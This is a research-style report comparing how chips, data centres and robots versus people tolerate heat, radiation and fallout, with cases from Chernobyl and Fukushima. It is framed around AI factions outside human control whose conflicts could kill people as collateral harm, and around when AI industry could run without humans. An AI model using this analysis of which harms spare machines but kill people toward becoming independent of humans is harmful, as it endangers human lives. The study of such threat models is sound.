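# Hostile environments that machines can tolerate and humans cannot survive

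## What does it mean to say that machines survive where people cannot?

Electronic machines and people break down under different conditions. A computer needs no oxygen, drinking water or food. A person can live without electricity, though most people today get their food and water from industries that need it. Radiation, extreme heat or cold, bad air, dust and failed harvests therefore harm machines and people unequally. Engineers have measured these effects on machines for spacecraft, reactors and computer halls, and physicians have measured them on people after accidents, wars and heatwaves, but the two groups rarely had reason to compare their results.

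Advanced AI is one reason to ask which kinds of damage machines can survive and people cannot. Suppose there were several AI factions that competed or fought with one another. A faction here is an AI system, or a group of them acting together, that no human controls. Some of the damage from their conflict or competition might do little harm to the factions but kill people as a side effect. This report calls that "collateral harm".

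Andrew Critch (2021) gave an early version of the question in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, using a story that involves no war. Companies automate their management, then their engineering, then nearly everything, because those that hold back lose business. The automated companies come to trade mostly with each other, and eventually the resources "critical to human survival but non-critical to machines" run out. Critch's examples are farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air.

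Whether oxygen is "non-critical to machines" depends on which machine is meant and how much of the machinery behind it is counted. A chip can run without oxygen, but many chips get their electricity from gas turbines, which need it. Machines can also depend on water, which *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) counts, along with power, cooling and optical links, among the physical limits on AI today.

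### Three levels of comparison

Machines can be compared with people at three levels. The lowest is a single part, usually a chip. For AI, the most important chip is the accelerator, which is built for AI computation, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or Google's TPU. The next level is the working machine: a robot with its motors, sensors and battery, or a data centre with its power and cooling. The highest is the industry that makes, powers, repairs and replaces the machines.

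| Level | Machines | People |
|---|---|---|
| Part | One chip | One unprotected person |
| Working system | A robot, or a data centre with power and cooling | A group in a shelter with air, water and food |
| Whole that renews itself | The industry that makes, powers and repairs machines | A population that feeds itself and raises children |

Comparisons within a row are fair, but the most striking claims about tough machines tend to rely on comparisons across rows, such as between a chip and an unprotected person, or between a bunker full of people and one robot.

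In orbit, the vacuum kills an unprotected person within minutes, while computers work for years. But people live in orbit too, inside a space station, and *AI Infrastructure in Space* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Hewlett Packard Enterprise ran its Spaceborne Computer aboard that same station. Both people and computers in orbit depend on supplies from the ground, since the farms and chip factories are all on Earth. Orbit is also hard on satellites. A vacuum has no air to carry heat off, so a satellite can only radiate its heat away, and telemetry from Li and colleagues' satellite BUPT-1 showed that heat and energy limited how much computing it could do. If something on a satellite breaks, normally nobody can go and fix it.

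During record heat in June 2026, the chillers failed in the data centre of Queen Alexandra Hospital in Portsmouth, southern England, as ServerNews reported in *Британская больница Queen Alexandra объявила о критическом инциденте* (2026). Digital services went down, and the hospital moved some planned appointments and procedures and warned visitors that the building was very hot. International Business Times UK's *NHS Heatwave Crisis* (2026) describes hospitals across England declaring critical incidents as the heat disrupted MRI scanners, cancer treatment machines and IT systems.

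A busy processor routinely runs hotter than any weather ever recorded, so warm air alone does not harm it, but its own heat does if nothing carries that heat away. The heatwave stopped the chillers, and a chip without cooling must slow down or switch off, which leaves it intact but useless. Meanwhile, the hospital kept treating at least some of its patients. Heatwaves do kill people, but in that building the computers failed first, which is the opposite of what a comparison between a chip and a person would have predicted.

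The same weather also affects the power supply. ABC News' *Heat adds to strains on areas with data centers* (2026) describes extreme heat in the eastern United States raising data centres' demand for energy and adding to the strain on power grids. A data centre with working chillers can still lose cooling if the grid fails.

### What a data centre needs from outside

A data centre is a facility that houses racks of servers, storage systems and networking equipment, plus everything that keeps them running. According to the International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI*, servers use about 60% of a modern data centre's electricity on average, storage about 5% and networking up to 5%. Cooling uses from about 7% in an efficient large site to over 30% in a less efficient company-run one. Data centres also have batteries and backup generators for outages, and lights and offices for staff.

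The first thing a data centre needs from outside is electricity, and few other buildings use nearly as much. According to the IEA, a traditional data centre draws 10 to 25 megawatts, while a large AI centre can draw more than 100 megawatts, as much electricity as 100,000 households use. The largest one under construction could use as much as 2 million households. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that data centres worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and projects that they will use 950 in 2030, around 3% of all electricity demand.

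The power supply has to be steady as well as large. AI servers repeatedly swing by more than half of their rated load within a second, so operators are adding batteries to smooth the swings. Some American developers, tired of waiting for grid connections, are building gas-fired power stations on site. The IEA calculates that a reliable on-site gas supply requires 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre's demand. Instead of the grid, these sites depend on gas from elsewhere and on turbines, which are in short supply after orders rose 70% in 2025. They may well cope with a blackout better than their neighbours, however.

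Cooling is the second need, and it follows from the first, because nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat. A site that draws 100 megawatts has to remove about 100 megawatts of heat continuously. This is hard because the heat is so concentrated. By 2027, a single rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households, and the IEA likens the heat from one such rack to the output of 30 gas boilers.

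Machines also depend on spare parts and people. High-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor in an AI accelerator, is scarce, and the IEA expects the shortage to last at least until the end of 2027. Some power equipment depends on inputs from a few producers, notably in China. Li and colleagues write that engineers design AI infrastructure on Earth around human maintenance, grid power, active cooling and dense networks. On Earth, somebody can usually repair, replace or reboot failed hardware, or shift its work to a neighbouring machine. In clusters of ten thousand accelerators, failures and stragglers limit performance more than the peak speed of the chips does.

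A data centre is unlikely to survive on its own. Thick walls can protect it from conditions that would kill a person outside, but it keeps working only while power, coolant, parts and technicians keep arriving.

### The industry behind the machines

The top level includes much more than a chip factory. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) traces the chain from chip design and design software through manufacturing equipment, materials, fabrication, memory, packaging and server assembly to networking and running cloud services. Suppliers at several of these stages are hard to replace. The Dutch company ASML has a unique position in extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on chips. Taiwan's TSMC is central to making and packaging advanced chips, and a small group of Korean and American firms supplies the high-bandwidth memory.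 All of them depend on mines, power stations and transport.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in the newsletter *Planned Obsolescence*, offers a test for when such an industry would count as having survived the loss of people. She defines a self-sufficient AI population as AI systems together with their chips, the industry that produces and powers those chips, and robots that can build and maintain that industry. To qualify, the AIs must be able to go on copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. Today's systems fail this test, as Cotra acknowledges. She writes that AIs that wiped out humanity before passing it "would be taking themselves down with us".

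Weaker versions of the test concern how many people the industry needs, instead of whether it needs any, so they bear more directly on collateral harm. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), a debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra asked the journalist Timothy B. Lee whether a few thousand people, with an AI instructing them through earpieces, could keep a civilization of millions of robots going. Lee thought not. If a resource comes from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do the 1% of the work that the robots cannot, and the same goes for telephone poles and crawl spaces all over the world. He guessed at one point that tens of millions of people would be needed, and later declined to pick between millions and hundreds of millions. Neither of them had a calculation, so the figures deserve little weight, but the reasoning is sound. Until the machine industry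 can do without people, damage that kills them also harms the industry, even if every chip is left intact.

### Hours, years and decades

Time is the second dimension, and leaving it out causes as much confusion as mixing levels. If every person on Earth died tonight and no machine was directly damaged, the data centres would still be running an hour later. Before long, faults on the untended grid would begin to cut off their power, and batteries and generators would only delay this. AI Impacts, a research group that has written about this scenario, puts the lifetime of a GPU at about five to seven years, after which it has to be replaced. The figure is uncertain because owners often retire working chips when newer ones are cheaper to run. Still, after some decades the only machines working would be those that an industry run entirely by machines had built or rebuilt.

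The machines had survived after an hour. Whether they survive for thirty years depends entirely on the top level, and no measurement of a single chip can settle it.

A reader of the AI Impacts post objected that it overstates the difficulties because it never treats them as problems an AI would be trying to solve. The reader thought that an AI would obviously need people for some time, and that the interesting question is how long. The objection is fair. A stock of spare chips would give AIs extra years, and Cotra points out that they could at first make more copies of themselves by shrinking their models to fit existing hardware. But Lee guessed, in the *Asterisk* debate, that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks in place, because so much of the knowledge exists only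 in the heads of the staff. If he is right, the accelerators could wear out before their replacements arrived. Cotra replied that AIs might have learned those skills beforehand, or might work them out quickly by trial and error.

"Survives" means little without a length of time. A person can live for minutes without oxygen, days without water, and weeks without food. A sheltered group with a year's supply of food would outlast two months of darkness but starve if the darkness lasted ten years. A population can lose a great many of its members and recover over generations, provided the land still grows food.

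The date of a disaster matters too, because machines' dependence on people is changing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how that dependence could end. Robots would mine materials, make parts, assemble more robots, and build factories and power plants, with people helping to build the first capable general-purpose robots. Humanoid robots would be in demand at first, since most equipment suits human bodies, and special-purpose ones would follow. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) makes the same point about machine industry in space, where dependence on human-controlled resources is "neither binary nor permanent" and can shrink by stages. Cotra thinks full self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty years, with a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. A disaster that would destroy both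 humanity and machine industry in 2026 might leave machine industry intact in 2046, though Cotra and Lee would give different odds of that.

### Units of radiation

Temperature is measured in degrees for both people and chips, so their tolerance of heat and cold is easy to compare. Comparing their tolerance of ionizing radiation takes more care, because people who study bodies and people who test chips report it in different units. Ionizing radiation consists of rays or particles with enough energy to knock electrons out of atoms.

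The basic unit of absorbed dose is the gray (Gy), equal to one joule of radiation energy deposited in each kilogram of material. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Gray (Gy)* defines it for "an object or person", which makes it possible to compare doses to machines and people. One gray would warm water by only about a four-thousandth of a degree, so radiation at such doses does harm by disrupting molecules in living cells or leaving stray electric charge in the insulating layers of a chip, rather than by heating.

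American engineers mostly use an older unit, the rad. One gray is 100 rads, so one krad (1,000 rads) is 10 Gy. A component rated at 100 krad has passed a test at 1,000 Gy. Mistaking krads for grays makes a comparison wrong by a factor of 10, and mistaking rads for grays makes it wrong by a factor of 100.

The sievert (Sv) applies only to living things. A dose in sieverts equals the dose in grays times a quality factor for the kind of radiation, because some kinds do more biological harm per joule than others. The US federal rules, in the eCFR's *Units of radiation dose*, set the factor at 1 for X-rays, gamma rays and beta radiation, 10 for high-energy protons and 20 for alpha particles. For neutrons, the factor rises from 2 for the slowest to 11, then falls to 3.5 for the fastest, with a default of 10 when the energy is unknown. One gray of gamma rays is therefore 1 sievert, and 0.1 gray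 of alpha particles is 2 sieverts.

These factors exist to limit long-term risks such as cancer in people who work with radiation. They poorly predict how fast a very large dose kills, so physicians usually use grays for that purpose. Sieverts don't apply to chips, and even in grays, the same beam gives silicon and human tissue somewhat different doses because they absorb different amounts of energy. Careful engineers write "rad(Si)" to show that they mean the dose in silicon.

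## How much radiation kills a person, and how much disables a chip?

A whole-body dose of about 4 gray of gamma rays, received in a short time, kills roughly half of the people who get no medical care. Some processors keep working after tens of thousands of times that dose, but other parts of an ordinary computer start to fail at only about three times that dose.

### How radiation kills a person

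Radiation kills cells mainly by breaking their DNA. Breaks through both strands are the hardest to repair. *Radiomitigators* (Obrador, Estrela and colleagues, 2026), a review of drugs that limit radiation injury after exposure, reports that even one unrepaired double-strand break can make a cell destroy itself. Cells that divide often are the most vulnerable, so as the dose rises, the bone marrow fails first, then the gut, then the blood vessels and nervous system. Physicians call the resulting illness acute radiation syndrome.

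Bone marrow makes blood cells. The US CDC's physician brochure *Acute Radiation Syndrome* puts the start of the full marrow syndrome at about 0.7 Gy, with some deaths from 1.2 Gy. The patient vomits within a day or two and may then feel well for one to six weeks while the marrow is dying. During this time, blood cells wear out and aren't replaced. Deaths result from infection and bleeding, because the patient eventually has too few white cells to fight infection and too few platelets to stop bleeding.

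From about 6 to 10 Gy, radiation also destroys the stem cells that renew the gut lining. Fluid leaks out, bacteria enter the blood, and death usually follows within two weeks. According to the CDC, about 10 Gy kills everyone exposed. Above 50 Gy, the circulation collapses, the brain swells, and the patient dies within three days. Some signs of this syndrome appear from 20 Gy. The Armed Forces Radiobiology Research Institute's *Medical Management of Radiological Casualties* (2022) puts its start much lower, at 12 Gy, and a review by Obrador and colleagues puts it at 8 Gy. Whichever threshold is right, very few people survive such doses.

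Medical care improves the odds of survival in the marrow range, because a patient who lives through the weeks without working marrow may recover. The table gives the median lethal dose, the dose that kills half of exposed people within 60 days.

| Care | Armed Forces Radiobiology Research Institute | Obrador and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5–4 Gy | 3.5–4 Gy |
| Supportive care, such as antibiotics and transfusions | 5–6 Gy | 4.5–7 Gy |
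| Best available, with early drugs or transplants to restore the marrow | 6–8 Gy | 7–9 Gy |

These figures are rough because they come from bombings and accidents. The CDC gives a wider range of 2.5 to 5 Gy. ORISE, an American institute that teaches radiation medicine, gives its 3.5 to 4 Gy for healthy young adults, but a real population also includes infants, old people and people with other injuries. Obrador and colleagues report that 28 of the 134 people with confirmed high doses at Chernobyl died, 16 of them mainly from skin injuries. The comparisons below use 4 Gy, the top of the range for people without treatment, because most people would get no intensive care after a disaster that also overwhelmed hospitals.

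Living tissue repairs itself, so a dose spread over a longer period does less harm than the same dose received at once (*Cell Therapies for Acute Radiation Syndrome*). Doctors rely on this in radiotherapy when they divide a large dose into small daily ones.

### How radiation wears out a chip

A chip has no dividing cells to lose. What degrades it is electric charge that gets stuck in the wrong place.

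Chips are built from transistors, tiny silicon switches insulated with layers of silicon dioxide, which is essentially glass. Radiation knocks electrons loose in all of these materials and leaves behind positively charged gaps called holes. In silicon and metal, both kinds of charge flow away almost at once. In the glass, according to Texas Instruments' *Radiation Handbook for Electronics*, the electrons leave within picoseconds, but the holes move slowly, over seconds, and some get trapped in flaws where the glass meets the silicon. This trapped positive charge builds up over the chip's life. Engineers track the build-up by the total ionizing dose, which is the total radiation dose the chip has accumulated.

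The trapped charge acts like a voltage that can't be switched off. A common type of transistor turns on when a positive voltage at its control electrode exceeds a threshold. Positive charge in the insulation lowers that threshold, so the transistor leaks current when it should be off. *Harsh Environments* (Maurer, Fraeman and colleagues, 2008), an explainer for spacecraft engineers, shows this effect in a programmable chip whose leakage stayed below 1 milliamp up to 30 krad (300 Gy) and reached 100 milliamps at 75 krad. The chip uses more power, its signals drift out of time, and at some dose it stops working because its transistors no longer turn off.

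In modern chips, the glass under each transistor's control electrode is much thinner than 10 nanometres and traps very little charge. The most vulnerable part is now the thicker glass between neighbouring transistors, where trapped charge lets current leak around a transistor's edge.

Spare chips stored switched off usually degrade more slowly under radiation than running ones, because a strong electric field makes the damage worse. There are exceptions, such as a voltage regulator that, according to Texas Instruments, survives a much higher dose when it is powered. How quickly the dose arrives also affects how well spares keep. Slow exposure is easier on people, but some parts built with bipolar transistors, an older type still common in power supplies, degrade more when a dose arrives over months than when the same dose arrives in minutes.

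Displacement damage is a separate process, in which a neutron or a fast proton knocks a silicon atom out of its place in the crystal. Enough of these defects degrade the silicon's electrical properties. The damage occurs throughout the silicon, and removing it requires heating to around 900 °C. It mostly affects solar cells, light-emitting diodes, image sensors and bipolar transistors, while the transistors in processors tolerate a lot of it. A robot near a neutron source might therefore lose its camera long before displacement damage disabled its processor.

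Both kinds of damage accumulate, but a single-event effect happens at once, when one particle leaves enough charge along its track to flip a bit or freeze a program. The chip usually works again after a correction or a restart. These errors also occur at ground level, but far less often than in space.

### Google's test of an AI chip

In November 2025 Google published the first radiation test of a modern AI accelerator, as part of a plan for data centres in orbit. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, put a Trillium TPU and its AMD-based host server in a beam of 67 MeV protons from a cyclotron in California. They expected a chip in their chosen orbit, behind the equivalent of 10 millimetres of aluminium, to receive about 150 rad a year, or 750 rad (7.5 Gy) over a five-year mission.

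The researchers ran the system at full power and aimed the beam from below to avoid the main heat sink. They used three kinds of program. One wrote patterns to the high-bandwidth memory beside the processor and read them back, one exercised the computing cores with little use of that memory, and one ran a complete transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models.

The memory was the part most sensitive to accumulated dose, and its stress tests began to show irregularities after 2 krad (20 Gy). All the other tests, including the transformer, kept working up to 15 krad (150 Gy), the highest dose the researchers tried on a single chip. They found no permanent failure from accumulated dose up to that point. The logic's limit could be much higher, but the researchers tested only one chip to that dose, so nobody knows how much other copies would vary.

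Temporary errors started far earlier:

| Event | Average dose per event |
|---|---|
| Silent data corruption (a wrong result with no error reported) | 17 rad |
| Memory error that the hardware detected but could not correct | 44 rad |
| Host server crash traced to its memory | 400 rad |
| Host server crash traced to its processor | 450 rad |
| TPU system crash | 5,000 rad |

At these rates, 4 Gy (400 rad) of protons would cause about 24 silent errors, nine uncorrectable memory errors and roughly two host crashes. The computer would need a couple of restarts, and someone would have to work out which of its results to discard. The same dose would give a person about an even chance of dying, or a somewhat higher one, because protons harm tissue slightly more than gamma rays do.

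In orbit, the dose arrives so slowly that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect only about one undetected error per 3 million answers, if the chip gives one answer a second. They consider this rate probably acceptable for running a finished model, but leave open whether it is acceptable for training, where one undetected error can affect every later computation.

A smaller test shows what such an error can look like. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) irradiated an ordinary circuit board with protons while it classified small pictures. Over monitored runs totalling 184.5 Gy, the work stopped seven times, and the operators had to restart a program, reboot the board or cycle its power. In two other episodes, the board kept running but gave wrong answers. In the longer one, it answered "bird" 39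 times in a row, although none of the pictures showed a bird and every monitor showed normal operation.

All nine faults occurred when the beam was wide enough to cover the memory and other circuitry around the processor. The researchers warn that this doesn't prove the memory caused the faults, because the wide-beam runs came later, when the board had already absorbed more radiation.

### Other chips, and the parts around them

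An older NASA experiment shows more clearly how much the surrounding parts matter. LaBel, Carts and colleagues (2013) exposed four ordinary AMD desktop processors to gamma rays while running them on commercial motherboards. The processors passed every performance test after doses of 1 million to 17 million rad (10,000 to 170,000 Gy). As far as the researchers knew, AMD had not designed them to withstand radiation.

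The motherboards did much worse, even though the researchers had put shielding around the processor to protect them. One memory module failed at 1.1 krad, or 11 Gy. A cooling fan degraded at about 4 krad, and one motherboard failed at 9.7 krad. The memory modules later passed on a separate tester, so they may have recovered or been only marginally damaged, but the computer had still stopped. The researchers had to keep moving the processors to fresh boards to continue the experiment.

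Earlier results suggest that processors became more tolerant of radiation as their features shrank. An Intel 80386, tested in 1993, failed between 5 and 7.5 krad, an Intel 80486 between 20 and 25 krad, and a Pentium III at about 500 krad. Chipmakers were not aiming for this improvement, and it may not continue. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that the trend does not hold beyond the 5-nanometre generation.

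Radiation-hardened parts get their tolerance from their design. Texas Instruments rates space products at 100 to 300 krad, and some silicon-germanium transistors have survived several million rad. One technique is to shape the transistor as a ring so that it has no edge for current to leak around. In an example from Maurer and colleagues, a ring-shaped transistor barely changed at around 100 krad, while a straight one on the same chip leaked badly. The ring takes up two to three times the area and can use more power.

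The following table divides each dose by 4 Gy to get the margin over an untreated person.

| Part and result | Dose | Margin | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC memory module, lowest failure | 11 Gy | about 3 | LaBel and colleagues |
| Trillium memory, first irregularities | 20 Gy | 5 | Agüera y Arcas and colleagues |
| PC cooling fan, degraded | 40 Gy | 10 | LaBel and colleagues |
| Intel 80386, failed | 50–75 Gy | 12–19 | LaBel and colleagues |
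| PC motherboard, failed | 97 Gy | 24 | LaBel and colleagues |
| Trillium logic, still working | 150 Gy | at least 37 | Agüera y Arcas and colleagues |
| Hardened space parts, rated dose | 1,000–3,000 Gy | 250–750 | Texas Instruments |
| AMD desktop processor, still working | up to 170,000 Gy | over 40,000 | LaBel and colleagues |

A computer needs its memory, fan and power supply, so whichever of these tolerates the least radiation sets the limit for the whole machine. For an ordinary PC, that limit may be only about three times the dose that kills an untreated person, even if some chips can withstand thousands of times the human lethal dose. With the best medical care, a person's median lethal dose comes close to the PC's limit.

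Radiation hardening would widen the gap between the dose that kills a person and the dose that disables a chip, but not for today's large AI models, because the accelerators that run them are all unhardened commercial parts. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) rules out hardened chips even for AI data centres in orbit, because they are expensive, slower and several manufacturing generations behind. A hardened controller could still keep a pump or a radio running where radiation would kill people.

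### Two weeks of fallout

Fallout is radioactive dust that settles after a nuclear explosion. Civil-defence planners estimate that its dose rate falls in proportion to t⁻¹·², where t is the number of hours since the explosion, so each sevenfold increase in time cuts the rate about tenfold. This rule is approximate and applies only after all the dust has landed.

Suppose the rate outdoors is 10 Gy per hour one hour after the explosion, which is very heavy contamination. Adding up the dose from then until hour T gives:

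Dose = 50 × (1 − T⁻⁰·²) gray

Two weeks is 336 hours, and 336⁻⁰·² is about 0.31, so the total dose is about 34 Gy. Roughly two thirds of it arrives by the end of the first day.

| Place | Dose in two weeks | Person | Ordinary server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors, or behind thin metal | 34 Gy | Reaches 4 Gy in about half an hour and dies | Memory may fail after 2.5 to 12 hours, while the processor probably survives |
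| Behind shielding that cuts the dose a hundredfold | 0.34 Gy | Mild symptoms at most, and a somewhat higher risk of cancer | No noticeable effect |

The server's times are based on the doses at which NASA's weakest memory module failed (11 Gy) and Google's memory became irregular (20 Gy). Google tested with protons, but fallout harms people and machines at a distance mainly through gamma rays. Gamma rays leave more trapped charge for the same dose, so the TPU's memory might become unreliable at a slightly lower dose than in Google's test. But gamma rays rarely cause single-event effects, so the server would probably not have the stream of silent errors that Google saw.

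The shielded row matters more for the comparison. A wall that cuts the dose a hundredfold does so for both people and servers. Both survive in equally good shelters, but people eventually have to come out for food and water.

Outdoors, fallout would kill unsheltered people but leave ordinary computers working over only a three- to fivefold range of intensity. The dose is proportional to the starting rate. If that rate were 1.2 Gy per hour instead of 10, two weeks outdoors would add up to 4 Gy. At 3.2 Gy per hour, the total would reach the 11 Gy limit of the weakest memory module, and at 5.8 Gy per hour, the 20 Gy limit of the TPU's memory. Because the dose is spread over days, people would survive slightly more than 4 Gy, which narrows the range further. If memory tolerated as much radiation as the TPU's logic, the range would be at least 37-fold. Much higher doses occur inside damaged reactors,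 where ordinary electronics have failed and stopped robots.

### Repair crews and lasting contamination

A server that survives the fallout still needs people to repair it. Respirators and protective suits keep radioactive dust out of the lungs and off the skin, but gamma rays pass through them, so a crew's only real protection outdoors is to keep the visit short. According to the Armed Forces Radiobiology Research Institute, US military commanders generally keep troops below an accumulated 0.75 Gy in operations other than war, and in war they restrict anyone who has exceeded 1.25 Gy from further radiological missions.

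In the example above, a technician who went outdoors one day after the explosion would reach 0.75 Gy in less than four hours. After two days it would take about nine hours, and after two weeks about 94. Each technician can use up that allowance only once, so a site that needed constant attention in the first days would soon run out of technicians. A data centre that could run untended for two weeks could then send each technician out for much longer. One that could not might be shut down by contamination too weak to harm a single chip, because the radiation would keep technicians away.

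Fallout decays fast at first, but some of its ingredients last for decades. Caesium-137, which also escapes in reactor accidents, loses half its radioactivity in about 30 years. On land where it delivers 0.1 Gy in the first year, roughly 30 times the natural background or more, nobody would get acute radiation syndrome. But the residents' risk of cancer would rise over the years, and children would be more at risk than adults. Obrador and colleagues add that more than 0.1 Gy very early in a pregnancy can prevent the embryo from implanting. A server on the same land would receive only about 4 Gy in all before the caesium decayed away, so it would never reach the 20 Gy at which the TPU's memory became irregular.

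Lasting contamination of this kind creates a far wider gap between people and computers than fresh fallout does, although it drives people away more than it kills them. The computers would still need people. A technician who lived elsewhere and worked outdoors on that land for 2,000 hours a year would receive about 0.02 Gy in the first year and less each year after, and would not reach the military's 0.75 Gy in a working lifetime. Such land could hold a staffed data centre for decades, even though it would be a bad place to raise children or grow food.

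## Why did robots fail at Chernobyl and Fukushima?

Radiation stopped some of the robots sent into the wrecked nuclear plants at Chernobyl and Fukushima, but rubble, tangled cables and weak radio signals also caused problems. For several robots, nobody established which of these caused the failure. In the worst places the radiation would have killed a person within minutes, so even a robot that broke down after an hour lasted longer than a person could have.

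### The roof at Chernobyl

The explosion at Chernobyl's fourth reactor in April 1986 threw nuclear fuel and graphite onto the roofs of the neighbouring third unit. Estimates of the radiation there vary widely. Yuri Semiolenko, the Soviet official responsible for the decontamination, spoke of a ruin emitting 1,000 rads (10 Gy) an hour, as Anderson reported in *Soviet Official Admits That Robots Couldn't Handle Chernobyl Cleanup*. Gizmodo gives 3,000 roentgens an hour at times and 10,000 in some areas, which correspond to roughly 30 and 100 Gy per hour in human tissue. Chernobyl Gallery's *Buriakivka* mentions claims of more than 120 Sv per hour. The rate must have varied from one piece of debris to the next, so all these figures could be right for different spots. A person would receive 4 Gy in 24 minutes at the lowest of these rates and in two minutes at the highest.

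The remote-controlled bulldozers that Soviet troops already had were too heavy for the damaged roofs. VNIItransmash, an institute that had worked on the Lunokhod moon rovers, therefore built a lighter machine, the STR-1, in less than two months. *STR-1 Specialized transport robot*, which draws on a 1993 book about planetary rovers, describes a six-wheeled vehicle that weighed about a tonne, moved at less than half a kilometre per hour and pushed debris with a blade 2 metres wide. Lead shielded its electronics, and its cameras had radiation-resistant glass. The engineers used relays for many of its circuits, because these electromagnetic switches contain no transistors for radiation to degrade.

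Accounts of how well the STR-1 robot worked are hard to reconcile. Chernobyl Gallery reports one claim that it worked for ten hours or less and cleared about 20 square metres, and another that the robot made it possible to remove 90 tons of debris. If both were true, each square metre would have held about 4.5 tons on average. *STR-1 Specialized transport robot* says the machine worked between 8 August and 10 October 1986, but acknowledges that robots "did not play a determining role" in cleaning the roofs. Engineers who admire a machine rarely understate what it did, so the smaller figure is probably nearer the truth.

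The sources also disagree about whether the STR-1 had a control cable. Chernobyl Gallery attributes some of the robot's troubles to a long cable that kept catching on objects and stiffened in the cold. The more technical account, which is the better source on this point, describes radio control and onboard batteries and gives the transmitter's power and range. The fixed cameras that watched the robot did have cables, as did some other robots, so the story may have started with one of those. One of the first scout robots got tangled in its own cable and is still inside the shelter around the reactor.

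The German-built Joker did worse. A helicopter set it down on the roof, where a piece of graphite soon jammed its tracks. Men went out and freed it by hand, taking high doses of radiation, but it stopped working shortly afterwards. According to Chernobyl Gallery, the Soviet authorities had understated the radiation by 90%, so the Joker's builders had prepared it for far too little. A machine that could last ten hours at the stated rate would last only one hour at the real rate. The Joker also kept absorbing radiation while it was stuck. Radiation probably caused the final failure, although the men could also have damaged the robot while prising the graphite out.

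Gizmodo's *The Robots of Chernobyl* reports that many of the roughly 60 robots used there had electronic and battery failures. The clearest testimony that radiation was a cause comes from Valery Legasov, a chemist who helped lead the response. In a passage that the tour company ChernobylX quotes in *News 5.3.2021* (2021), he recalled that on even ground in strong radiation, it was usually the robots' control modules that failed. Semiolenko blamed moisture and debris as well as radiation. Some of the moisture may have come from the clean-up, since robots that had withstood the radiation often stopped working after crews washed them with jets of water.

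Legasov thought that bulldozers worked best in the early stages, whether they were radio-controlled or had a driver in a lead-covered cab. The lead shielded the driver from radiation, as it did the STR-1's circuits.

Soldiers with shovels replaced the robots on the roof. Gizmodo reports that each soldier worked for at most 40 seconds, while Safar Publishing, which is promoting a book on Chernobyl's machines, puts the figure at 90. At 100 Gy per hour, 90 seconds would have meant a dose of 2.5 Gy, enough to kill some of the men, so shifts that long make sense only where the radiation was much weaker. A robot that failed after half an hour would have worked for as long as 45 soldiers on 40-second shifts. The soldiers' advantages were their numbers and their ability to step over rubble and pick things up, not a higher tolerance for radiation.

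### The first robots at Fukushima

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. Dose rates were above 0.1 Sv per hour in many places near the reactor buildings and exceeded 1 Sv per hour in many areas inside. The rates inside would kill people who stayed for several hours, but they were at most about a tenth of the lowest figure for Chernobyl.

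The available robots and construction machines either had no protection against radiation or had makers who published nothing about it. *Radiation Tolerance and Management Method of Robots and Unmanned Heavy Construction Machines* (Kawatsuma and Asama, 2016) describes how engineers estimated what the machines could tolerate, starting from tests that Japan's nuclear research organisations had done in the 1980s and early 1990s. Cables and oils had survived at least about 10,000 Gy, but some semiconductors only about 10 Gy. The weakest parts were processors, memory and camera sensors, which mostly tolerated a few tens of gray, so a robot's chips would fail long before its motors or wiring.

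In April 2011, researchers irradiated the parts intended for Quince, a Japanese robot designed for disasters in cities. The camera failed at 169 Gy, while the processors and other control chips still worked at 200 Gy. The modern parts tolerated more radiation than the old data suggested, although the researchers tested few samples and tolerance varies between batches.

Lead shielding around the electronics would have added tens of kilograms or more to a small robot, and it would have blocked the view of any camera it covered. Imported radiation-hardened chips posed another problem because their makers wanted them back after use, or proof of their destruction, and recovering them from a contaminated machine would have exposed workers to more radiation.

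Kawatsuma and Asama's solution was to attach dosimeters near the electronics and replace parts before the dose reached a set limit. They chose 20 Gy for construction machines, because a broken one would block the way, and 30 Gy for ordinary robots, because a worker could retrieve a small robot or kick it aside. They set Quince's limit at 150 to 200 Gy, based on its own tests. At 1 Gy per hour, an ordinary robot could work for 30 hours before reaching its limit.

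This seems to have worked. By March 2015, nearly 50 machines had gone in, and Kawatsuma and Asama knew of none confirmed to have been stranded by radiation damage. Radiation could have stranded some without confirmation, since engineers can't easily examine a robot that never comes back. But IEEE Spectrum's *Fukushima Robot Operator Writes Tell-All Blog* describes American PackBots performing remarkably well after repeated trips into high radiation. Two of them recorded the first videos inside the buildings of reactors 1, 2 and 3.

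The PackBot operators had more trouble with communication. Radio was unreliable inside the buildings, so they practised with an optical cable about 300 metres long, which the robot had to avoid running over on the stairs. A technician outside drove a truck over one such cable and nearly cut it. The robots replaced people in the most dangerous rooms, but because no communication system reached farther, the operators still had to work close to the reactors, steering with a game controller while wearing several pairs of gloves.

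### Two robots in February 2017

The most famous failures happened at Fukushima in 2017, inside Unit 2's containment vessel, the steel shell around the reactor. TEPCO, the plant's owner, wanted to see the space under the reactor, where melted fuel had fallen. In late January, it pushed cameras in on long pipes and estimated the dose rate at up to 530 Sv per hour.

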